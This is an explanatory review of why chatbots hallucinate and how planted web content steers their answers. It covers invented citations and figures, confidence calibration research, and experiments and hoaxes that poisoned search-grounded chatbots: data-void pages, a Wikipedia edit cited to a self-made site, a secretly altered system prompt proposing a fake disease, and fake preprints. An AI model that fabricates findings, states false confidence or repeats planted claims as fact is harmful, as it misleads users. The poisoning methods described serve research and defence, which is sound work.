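In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper on using poetry to talk to people about environmental change. The summary included a claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the paper contains no such figure and doesn't study memory. Illingworth noticed the error only because he had written the paper, and he remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked". This is a single anecdote, but it shows why exact numbers are an unreliable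 sign of accuracy, since a model can produce one as easily as a vague word like "somewhat".

Academic citations take this furthest because they require so many exact details, including authors, a title, a journal, a year and often a DOI (a code that links to the paper online). The 2026 paper *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* distinguishes references to papers that don't exist from references that get a real paper's details wrong. It cites an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66% were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong details.

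Researchers at Deakin University had ChatGPT write six literature reviews on mental health. According to Mallett (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, the results were:

| Type of citation | Number | Share of all 176 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | 35 | 20% |
| Real paper with wrong details | 64 | 36% |
| Real and correct | 77 | 44% |

The article's headline is therefore wrong about fabrication, because its "more than half" also includes real papers cited with errors, such as a wrong page number. The invented papers are still the more serious problem. ChatGPT supplied a DOI for more than 94% of them, and 64% of those DOIs led to a real paper on an unrelated topic. A reader who checked only that the link worked would have accepted those citations.

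Hallucinated citations now appear in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers for titles that matched no known publication. Some references failed to match even before chatbots existed, because of misprints or obscure sources, so they counted only the rise above that earlier level. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, extrapolating from data up to August. The method can't show whether any particular reference is invented or prove that language models caused the rise, though the timing fits, and fields with more AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references.

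Invented references are a small share of all references, from 0.21% in the biology collection bioRxiv to 1.91% in the social-science collection SSRN. Most of the affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones, which makes the fakes harder to notice than in a list that is mostly fake. Some of the invented references name people the researchers could not identify. Others name real scientists, who had published 69% more than the scientists named in comparable real references, so a familiar name does not show that a reference is real.

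Expert readers often miss hallucinated references too. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, and a correctly formatted one gives them little reason to check it.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers have three main ways to estimate uncertainty that a chatbot's answer doesn't express. They can read the token probabilities, ask the question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree, or ask the model how sure it is.

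In the composer example, the date has a probability of 12%, which correctly signals doubt. But the result depends on which tokens the researchers include. If the sentence has nine other tokens, each with a probability of 98%, the average over all ten is 89%. That average mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and it is a poor guide to whether the date is right.

Asking the same question several times also reveals the model's uncertainty. At a temperature of 1, two separate replies would give the same date only 4.5% of the time (the sum of the squared probabilities). This method needs no access to the model's internals, but each extra reply takes time and costs money. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake each time, as it may when it has learned a false association, such as Obama being born in Chicago.

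The third method, asking the model "How sure are you?", is the easiest for a user. But the model produces its reply in the same way it produced the date, so "95%" may reflect an internal signal or may only be what people tend to write after an answer.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared all three methods in 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using questions in seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the four option letters were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten answers, hedging words such as "probably", and finally stated percentages. The models tended to state multiples of five, and some stated a confidence below 25%, which makes little sense for the answer picked as the best of four.

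The order changed when the researchers removed the answer options and let the models write freely. The average token probability differed from the models' accuracy by about 54 percentage points, compared with 49 for hedging words. Terranova and colleagues explain that token probabilities in free text measure fluency, as in the composer example. Hedging words were still a poor guide to accuracy. This check covered only models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, but it is closer to how people use chatbots than a multiple-choice test is.

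A model's confidence helps identify its errors only if it tends to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. AUROC measures this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good calibration alone isn't enough. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but those forecasts don't distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones.

- *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Confidence read from the first token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA, one of its two sets of questions. It beat repeated sampling and stated confidence in five of six comparisons and was within 0.002 of the best in the other. Stated confidence averaged 0.700 over both sets.
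- *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. It stated the highest level of confidence on 97.7% of questions but got only 57% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while the spread of its token probabilities reached 0.701. Agreement over ten repeated answers scored 0.999, which is almost perfect.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini 50 difficult science questions and measured the correlation with correctness, for which 0 means no relationship. Agreement between answers scored 0.31, stated confidence 0.21, and the probability the model gave to "True" when judging its own answer 0.19. With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance.

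The first result fits the composer example, because in a very short answer the model often chooses between candidates at the first token. It may not apply to long replies that open with "The composer was". The third result is a reason not to rank the methods too firmly. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about which signal is best, and finds that the best signal can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers.

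The AUROC of 0.999 for Gemma's repeated answers is unusually high. When Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions, they found AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28% of them.

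### Putting the doubt into words

Because abstaining has such serious drawbacks, Yona and colleagues want models to give uncertain answers with a matching hedge. They define a hallucination as a confident error, so "possibly 14 March 1874, but I'm largely guessing" would not count as one even if the date were wrong. This fits the usual definition fairly well, since the chatbot no longer presents the date as true. A developer could exploit this definition by making the model hedge every answer, so they also require each hedge to reflect the model's internal confidence in that answer. A model should say "I'm confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm unsure" when it might give a different one.

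This goal is easier to reach than truth, because the model's words only have to match its own probabilities. A chatbot that would wrongly answer "Chicago" every time could therefore state it with full confidence and still meet the goal perfectly. Yona and colleagues call such consistent errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can fix them.

Current models don't meet even this easier goal. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that a model's internal confidence when it used the same hedging phrase differed substantially from one set of questions to another. A user who has learned how confident a model is when it says "probably" about easy trivia therefore can't assume it is equally confident when it says "probably" about hard science.

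Readers also differ in how they interpret expressions of confidence. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that various phrases conveyed. For English phrases, the two were 23 percentage points apart on average. Japanese readers assigned less confidence to phrases meant to express high certainty than readers of most other languages did, while Italian and Hindi readers assigned more confidence to the weakest phrases. A chatbot that translated its hedges word for word would give different impressions in different countries.

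Developers might also worry that users will prefer a rival chatbot that sounds decisive. Yona and colleagues reply that a chatbot can mark one date or one line of code as doubtful without weakening the rest of its answer. That seems right for long answers, but it helps less when the doubtful date is the whole answer. Commercial pressure is also strongest where users can't easily tell which chatbot is right.

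### What readers do with a confident error

The missing hedge would matter less if readers treated every chatbot answer as a guess. In *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026), Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital tested this by giving 41 doctors brain scans to diagnose with a chatbot's help. They had secretly changed the chatbot's system prompt so that it proposed "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that doesn't exist, as the most likely diagnosis. Yamashita (山下, 2026) describes the study in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用*.

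Eighteen of the doctors (44%) put the invented disease on their own list of possible diagnoses. Experience made a large difference:

| Training in neuroradiology | Doctors | Listed the invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| More than six months | 15 | 0 |

The word "trusted" in the article's headline is too strong for what most of these doctors did. Fifteen of the 18 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and put the invented one second or third. The median confidence in the invented diagnosis was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice. The chatbot's help raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 52% to 61%, and those who accepted the invented disease improved as much as those who rejected it.

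Although the doctors didn't follow the chatbot blindly, many of the less experienced ones treated a non-existent disease as a real possibility, which in a hospital could lead to an unnecessary test. The account includes no mention of a comparison group that saw the disease with a warning such as "I can't find this in the literature", so it's unclear how much of the effect came from confident wording. Some doctors may have assumed the disease was real but rare, even though they had never heard of it.

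Tone seems to matter, according to an experiment by Liao and Sundar. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people were more likely to trust a chatbot the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the person's question. A chatbot can combine this cue with the flat style of an encyclopedia by giving an exact date in a friendly reply.

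### Missing caveats in everyday answers

Invented diseases and obscure composers are extreme cases. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact has been asking leading chatbots the same set of more ordinary questions every day. After ten weeks, it published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which its staff had assessed the answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria included whether the answers were accurate, up to date and consistent, and whether the chatbots communicated uncertainty.

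Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects, but less dramatic problems recurred. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave a single rule for the whole UK when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A user in Scotland could therefore get an answer that is correct for England, with no hint that it needs checking.

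Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens across everything people ask. Unlike the composer's birthday, an outdated benefit rate may get a probability of 95% from a model, because the old figure appears all over its training text. Reading the model's token probabilities or asking it ten times would then reveal no uncertainty. The answer needs a date or a place ("as of 2025", "in England"), but the model can add one only if it identifies the fact as one that can change or vary by place.

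## How one web page can become the chatbot's answer

A chatbot that searches the web can look up a changed benefit rate instead of relying on its training, but its answer then depends on the pages it finds. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how much influence a single page can have. The researchers, at New York University Abu Dhabi, made up the claim that small aircraft are always red and published a page that explained it with a fictional "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". They asked three chatbots why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red, wording the question in three ways for each. Of the nine replies, six cited the page, two included a link to it, and one left it out.

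### From the question to the reply

To answer such a question, a chatbot decides whether to search, writes a query, gets a list of pages, reads some of them and writes a reply. Any of these steps could keep a false claim out of the reply.

If the chatbot answers without searching, it can't repeat a page that went online last week. But it most needs to search when a subject is obscure or recent, because its training text contains little about it. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared a chatbot's yes-or-no answers with and without Google Search, and searching changed only 46 of 1,000. In most of those cases, the chatbot became more inclined to accept risky treatments, often because it had retrieved unreliable pages such as anecdotal blogs.

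The wording of the query then affects which pages the search finds. A general query about aircraft paint might bring up pages from manufacturers and safety agencies, while one that repeats the question's odd premise is more likely to match a page written around that premise. When Guerra and colleagues added phrases from each planted page to neutral questions, the share of responses containing the page's content or a link to it rose from 31% to 39%. They don't report whether that difference could be due to chance.

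The search engine can then leave the page out of its results, which was the most effective barrier in the experiment. The researchers put 15 of their pages on new websites and left search engines to find them unaided, and none of those pages appeared in a response. But a search engine ranks pages against one another, so a poor page can rank first when few other pages cover the subject.

A page that the search returns may still have no influence, because chatbots use only a small part of what they retrieve. In data that Guerra and colleagues collected in autumn 2025, ChatGPT cited 229 of the 9,587 pages it retrieved, or about 2%. This selection could remove unreliable pages, but it may favour relevance over reliability. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that a text's similarity to the question strongly predicted whether a model would adopt its answer, for every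 model tested except GPT-4. The text's readability made no difference. A page written to answer one strange question is usually the most relevant page for that question, whether or not it is true.

While writing the reply, the model can still compare sources, add a warning or abstain, but it often does none of these. It can also give a wrong answer when the pages are accurate. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) found that search agents sometimes answer a question with true evidence about a similar one. For example, an agent asked who won a race in 2025 might name the 2024 winner. Telling the agents to check the question's exact conditions made these errors less common but didn't eliminate them.

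### Data voids

A data void is a search topic on which little or no reliable content exists. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term in 2018. According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, he and danah boyd had noticed people building up web content around unfamiliar terms. These people wanted anyone who searched for the term to find a whole collection of material with the same message, rather than a single website.

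*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, Texas, a town of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly automatically generated listings, such as weather reports and directory entries. Someone could have changed those results fairly easily, because almost nobody wrote about the town or searched for it.

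A void can also become important suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town's name to Antifa, the anti-fascist movement, and influenced the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline saying "Antifa" was responsible, "According to Far-Right Media". Search pages cut off those last words, the only sign that the claim was doubtful.

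So a list of links can mislead people too, and most of them don't look far. On Bing, fewer than 3% of searches led anyone past the first page. But a list also shows what else the search found. Someone who searched for red aircraft at the airshow might see one unfamiliar site with the explanation, a few pages about other things, and nothing from an aviation authority or a newspaper, which is a reason to doubt the explanation. A chatbot reduces these results to a paragraph that reads like any well-supported answer. A citation shows which page the claim came from, but not that the search found no other page supporting it.

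*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that chatbots are generally reliable on heavily covered events but do worse where there is little credible coverage, including in languages with few reliable sources. This fits the idea of a data void, but the tests compared different topics rather than the same topic with more and less coverage, and many used Kremlin-linked falsehoods. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a product meant to prevent such errors.

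### The Abu Dhabi experiment

Guerra and colleagues drafted 90 invented claims and kept 56. To check that a topic was a void, they asked ChatGPT-5.2 for everything it could find and looked for topics on which it searched but reported little or nothing. ChatGPT then wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, including made-up names and details that the researchers would recognise in a reply. The topics cover the five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd describe in the later edition of their report:

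| Kind of void | Why reliable pages are scarce | Example from the experiment | Responses with the page's content or link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reporters haven't caught up yet | Red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow | 49% |
| New term | Only its inventors use it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 33% |
| Outdated term | Writers dropped it, but people still search for it | "Heart balm actions", given a modern meaning | 29% |
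| Fragmented concept | An unusual phrase misses the pages about the usual one | "Dual proof login" for two-factor authentication | 27% |
| Problematic query | Reliable writers seldom address the loaded question | Governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas | 19% |

After allowing for other differences between the pages, only breaking news did reliably better than average, and only problematic queries did reliably worse. The researchers suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they didn't test this.

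They asked ChatGPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro the questions in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They collected all 504 responses 25 days after the pages went online. The chatbots "cited" the page in 144 responses, which included its content with a link. They "used" it in 5, which included the content without a link, and "listed" it in 7, where the link appeared among the sources but the content wasn't in the answer. Together these make up 31% of all responses, or 42.3% without the 15 pages on the sites that search engines had to discover unaided.

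Those percentages are higher than the share of responses that presented a falsehood as true, because they also count replies that linked to the page to question it. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, repeated the content without a warning. For pages on the more visible sites, the share was 30%. Some of these responses may have done little harm, since a page that describes two-factor authentication under an odd name can be mostly right.

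Before publishing anything, the researchers asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics. It denied the claim in 17 replies and connected the question to something real in the other six, three of which also contained unsupported statements. So without a planted page, ChatGPT seldom made up an answer. However, the researchers had chosen topics partly because ChatGPT reported finding little about them, so these replies are weak evidence of how it handles obscure questions in general.

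#### The choice of chatbot

Overall, the page's content or link appeared in 33% of Gemini's responses and 30% of those from each of the other two chatbots. The statistical analysis found no reliable difference between them. But the averages hide a large difference in how the chatbots treated different websites:

| Website hosting the page | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
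| Established for more than six years | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New, but reported to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New, left for search engines to discover | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row compares the chatbots on the same pages. Gemini was about twice as likely as ChatGPT to include a page from the established site, but only a third as likely to include one from a new site reported to Google. The main analysis estimated a single effect for each chatbot, so it couldn't detect this pattern. All 20 pages in the first row were on one domain, so the pattern may reflect how different search systems rated that domain, and it doesn't show that one chatbot is generally safer than another.

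#### Sceptical questions

A sceptical question made the page slightly less likely to appear. It also made a warning more likely when the page did appear, and the two effects add up:

| Tone of the question | Page's content or link appeared | Warning, if cited or used | Content repeated without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

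The last column gives the share of all responses in each tone. Guerra and colleagues tested the first two outcomes separately and found a reliable effect of tone on warnings but not on whether the page appeared. They didn't test the combined measure, on which sceptical wording looks more useful than their main result suggests. Even with sceptical wording, about one in seven responses repeated the planted content without a caveat.

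Tone and the choice of chatbot may still make a difference, despite the lack of a reliable effect on appearance. With only 56 topics, the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds relative to the average, but not smaller effects. Halving the odds would lower a rate of 31% to about 18%. Their data would be consistent with a sceptical question lowering it to about 23%, which many users would find worthwhile.

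#### Limits and safeguards

The experiment didn't test well-covered subjects for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the void. The researchers explain that such a comparison would have to hold the topic constant, because success already varied greatly from one void to another. The results also changed over time. Between the last two daily runs, the outcome changed for 14% to 18% of the topics, depending on the chatbot. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently. However, the experiment used only one page per topic, and an attacker could plant several that appear to confirm each other.

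False pages on the public web could have misled readers, so the researchers used fictional people and organisations, avoided actionable medical advice and discarded a claim about an invented health regimen. They tied the breaking-news claims to harmless events such as trade fairs, except for an absurd story about acrylic nails, which they tied to the Epstein case. They didn't promote the pages, and they took them down after the experiment. They also turned off the ChatGPT setting that allows OpenAI to train on conversations. But their instructions for writing the pages ruled out any notice that the content was fictional, so anyone who came across a page had to notice that it was odd without help.

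### When a page contradicts what the model has learned

The model had learned little in training that could contradict most of the Abu Dhabi pages, because their subjects were new or obscure. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a supplied text contradicts what the model learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that states "The capital of France is London" and then asks for the capital of France. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes two other kinds of conflict, one between supplied texts and one within the model's own memory. The last kind becomes visible when rewording a question changes the model's answer.

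Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore a supplied text that contradicts what they have learned. This can protect them from a hoax, but it can also make them disregard a correction. The protection depends on how believable the text is. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the less plausible a passage was, the more the models relied on their own knowledge. Research reviewed in *Memory vs. Context?* found that coherently presented evidence in the prompt strongly influences the answer. A bare sentence about London is therefore a poor test of how much a well-written page can influence a model.

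The same review describes attempts to find which parts of a model determine whether it follows its memory or the supplied text when they conflict. Some attention heads seemed to make the model rely on memory and others on the text, but later work found that a head's effect can reverse when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore unlikely to make a model reliably favour either source.

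In a data void, the model can't answer from memory and may have only one source. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examines how models respond with and without a second source, using invented subjects such as a fictional disability institute. In the first test, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, such as a piece of fan fiction in which a character mentions the institute's budget. The instructions were to ignore sources that weren't clearly trustworthy and to abstain if unsure. In the second test, the model also received a reliable document, such as an encyclopedia article, with a slightly different figure.

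| Model | Failed to abstain, untrustworthy source alone | Failed to give the reliable source's answer when both were present |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99–100% | 1–28% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% |
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91–96% | 18–46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% |

The ranges cover different combinations of sources, and o3 stayed at or below 8% in all but one combination. The models usually used the better source when given both, so they could evidently distinguish the two, but most repeated the worse source when it was the only one provided. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may overstate the problem today. The contrast between the two columns is still the most direct evidence here for why a void matters, because both columns cover the same models and the same kinds of documents.

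However, a chatbot can give a false answer even when true pages are available. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial internets with 15,476 articles in total and asked models questions they had to answer by searching. Adding one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available, and the model could use its search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds, but it rarely searched much further and remained highly confident in its wrong answers.

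The two studies differ in how much work the model had to do. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave the model the reliable document, with its web address and a direct answer. In the artificial internets, the model had to notice a conflict, look for more evidence and combine several articles, because no single true article contained the complete answer. The false article may have been the easiest to use. A chatbot searching the web is usually in a situation closer to the artificial internets.

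### Which signs of credibility models respond to

A page's position in the search results may matter less than that experiment suggests. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. When they inserted one misleading document into the results for each task, the average share of reports endorsing its false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. In the six open-source setups, the rate was similar whether misleading documents were at the front of the results (66.2%), spread through them (65.5%) or at the back (64.5%). Writing style and the apparent authority of the institution behind the document had more influence.

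The agents could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all judged misleading, and three of those models also ran the open-source research agents. So the same model could reject a document when its only task was to check it, then adopt the document's conclusion while writing a report. The researchers inserted the documents themselves, so the 54.7% doesn't account for the difficulty of getting a page into the search results.

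*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found a similar gap with impossible statistics. In one case, several workplace messages put a company's customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst reported 49%, with a range of 48.97% to 49.03%. For a sample of 2,400 customers, that range should be about four percentage points wide, not 0.06. Models identified this kind of flaw at least 95% of the time when they only had to review the claim, but when they had to weigh it against the other messages, it influenced their answers nearly as much as a valid statistic did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious in its written reasoning but still estimated retention at 52% to 55%, close to the analyst's figure.

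Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible description of methods increased influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics. Jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing. The models responded to text that resembled competent analysis without checking whether the numbers were possible. But in the Abu Dhabi experiment, features such as statistics and citations had no detectable effect on whether a page appeared. That would make sense if these features matter mainly when sources compete, since a planted page in a void has few competitors.

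The source named for a claim also affects a model's answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with two tables about the same fictional person or thing, differing in one detail. It measured how the models' answers shifted when each table was attributed to a source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. This is often sensible, but a page's author can invent an official-sounding name. When "Can't be answered" was an option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, although the tables contained no evidence for either answer.

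Repetition could overturn this preference. When the table from a social media user appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table, even though the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. Attributing a single table to two users had far less effect, so the models were reacting more to the repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that adding more misleading documents after the first did not consistently increase the effect. Both results can be right, because Schuster and colleagues presented the false claim alongside a competing one, while in many of Zhu and colleagues' research tasks one misleading document was already enough.

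## Hoaxes planted to test chatbots

Journalists, marketers and researchers have planted hoaxes to see which chatbots would repeat them. These tests are much less rigorous than the Abu Dhabi experiment, but they cover more chatbots and more places to put a false claim, including Wikipedia, Reddit and a server for scientific papers.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a championship in South Dakota that never took place. Some of his rivals were imaginary, and others were real reporters who had agreed to appear. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results and ChatGPT repeated the claim in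 less than a day, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

Germain had picked a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's chart of search interest in the topic is a flat line. He then repeated the trick with an article about imaginary traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. Kendra Pierre-Louis interviewed him for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* and typed "best traffic cops at Hula-Hooping" into Google during the recording. The AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic. So the trick also worked for someone other than Germain, though her query closely matched the subject of his article.

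An attempt to copy the hoax failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked her first in a hot-dog contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that more web pages repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say it was false. If he is right, exposing a hoax can strengthen it. His explanation is a guess about a single attempt, but it fits Schuster and colleagues' finding that repeated text can outweigh a better source.

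Claude's result is hard to interpret, because Claude may have read the article and discounted it, or its search may never have found it. The test shows that a single self-published article can change the answers of widely used products. Readers can't infer from it how often such hoaxes would work, because people whose hoaxes fail have less reason to write about them.

### The card-game champion

In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Stoner, a security engineer, describes a hoax of his own that also used Wikipedia and took about 20 minutes to set up. In early 2025, he registered the web address 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release there, written by a language model, announcing that he had won the world championship of 6 Nimmt! in Munich. The card game is real and dates from 1994, but as far as Stoner knows it has no world championship. He then added a paragraph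 about his victory to Wikipedia's article on the game and cited his own website as the source.

When Stoner asked a few chatbots who the world champion was, several leading models gave his name. He doesn't identify them in his text or mention any that abstained. The Register's *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple to poison large language models* reported the test in April 2026. The headline is slightly misleading, because Stoner changed what the models retrieved, not the models. He expects the claim to survive in models trained on copies of Wikipedia from that period, but he didn't test this.

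Stoner calls the method circular citation. A reader finds the championship on Wikipedia, follows the footnote and finds a press release with the same claim. Both apparent sources come from Stoner, so the second adds no evidence. He suggests that Wikipedia and AI developers look for recent additions whose only source is a website registered at about the same time.

It isn't clear that the chatbots needed both sources, because Stoner didn't try the website or the Wikipedia edit alone. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, no page on a new website appeared in an answer when search engines had to find the site unaided, which suggests that the Wikipedia edit was mainly responsible for the chatbots repeating Stoner's claim. That would make Wikipedia's editors an important safeguard, but they left the paragraph up for more than a year, and it disappeared within minutes of Stoner publishing his account.

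### The paperweight company

Makosiewicz (2025), in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, invented a company called Xarumei that supposedly makes luxury paperweights, including one priced at $8,251. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. He made a website for the company with an AI tool in about an hour, then put 56 questions to eight AI products. Many of the questions had a false premise, such as a celebrity's endorsement or a defective batch of paperweights.

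For a second round, he added an official list of questions and answers (an FAQ) to the company's website. It denied several rumours and declined to give production figures. He also planted three stories that contradicted the FAQ and each other:

- A blog put the workshop in Nova City, California, a city that doesn't exist, and gave it 23 "master artisans".
- A supposed insider on Reddit put it in Seattle, with 11 artisans and a different founder.
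- An "investigation" on the publishing site Medium debunked some of the more obvious falsehoods, then added new ones, including a warehouse in Portland and a founder called Jennifer Lawson.

He then asked the same 56 questions again:

| Product | With only the company's website online | After the FAQ and the planted stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 53 or 54 of 56 answers right | Under 7% of answers repeated planted claims |
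| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often declined to treat the company as real | Nearly 40% of answers repeated planted claims |
| Google's AI Mode | Often declined to treat the company as real | Adopted the Medium and Reddit stories |
| Perplexity | About 40% of answers wrong | Nearly 40% of answers repeated planted claims |
| Grok 4 | Some correct answers, some large inventions | Repeated planted claims as fact |
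| Microsoft Copilot | Good on neutral questions, poor on leading ones | Blended details from all three stories |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the company didn't exist | Said the company didn't exist |

This test is more informative than the other hoaxes because its first round shows how the products answered before anyone planted the stories. When Makosiewicz asked why everyone on X was praising the paperweights, Copilot answered that they had become a "cult favorite" among professionals, although there was no such praise. Gemini's answers were cautious at first, but became less so once there were planted stories to repeat. In the second round, it relied on one planted claim to reject another, correctly answering that the Nova City workshop was fictional but giving the Portland warehouse as the real location.

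Claude never repeated a planted claim, but it never used the company's website either. Makosiewicz sent most of his questions through programming interfaces, where web search is often a separate option, so Claude may not have been searching the web. If so, the test doesn't show whether Claude would have rejected the planted claims had it found them.

Makosiewicz's results don't establish his conclusion that in AI search "the most detailed story wins, even if it's false". The planted stories were more detailed than the FAQ, but they also appeared on different websites, and the most successful one was written like journalism. Any of these differences could explain why the products used the stories. One way to separate the causes would be to test two versions of the Medium article that differ only in how many details they give.

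The FAQ was also a weak competitor. "Roughly 600 per year" answers the question of how many paperweights Xarumei sells better than "We don't publish unit counts." But the company was imaginary, so a chatbot that gave the number had no true figure to overlook, and the official FAQ was no more factual than the Reddit post. The test measured whether the products would favor a company's own website over outside sources. That is the right choice if the outsiders are lying and the wrong one if they have uncovered a real lawsuit.

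Ahrefs also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The article advises companies to publish more detailed material about themselves and to monitor what others write about them, and it recommends Ahrefs' own tools for the monitoring. Makosiewicz also graded the answers himself. None of this makes the recorded answers false, and the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too large for lenient grading to explain. But the percentages come from a test with many questions designed to mislead, and ordinary questions about a company would probably produce fewer errors.

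### Bixonimania

Bixonimania is an invented condition in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made it up with her team in early 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a website for research that has not been peer reviewed.

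Both papers contain many signs that they are fake. Their lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictional Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep, reports that a program detected the disease with 92% accuracy. It adds that this is impressive "as this entire paper is made up", and it thanks a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals", some with skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI.

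Chatbots still described the disease as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Neither Smithsonian nor Osmanovic Thunström names a chatbot that rejected the disease at the time.

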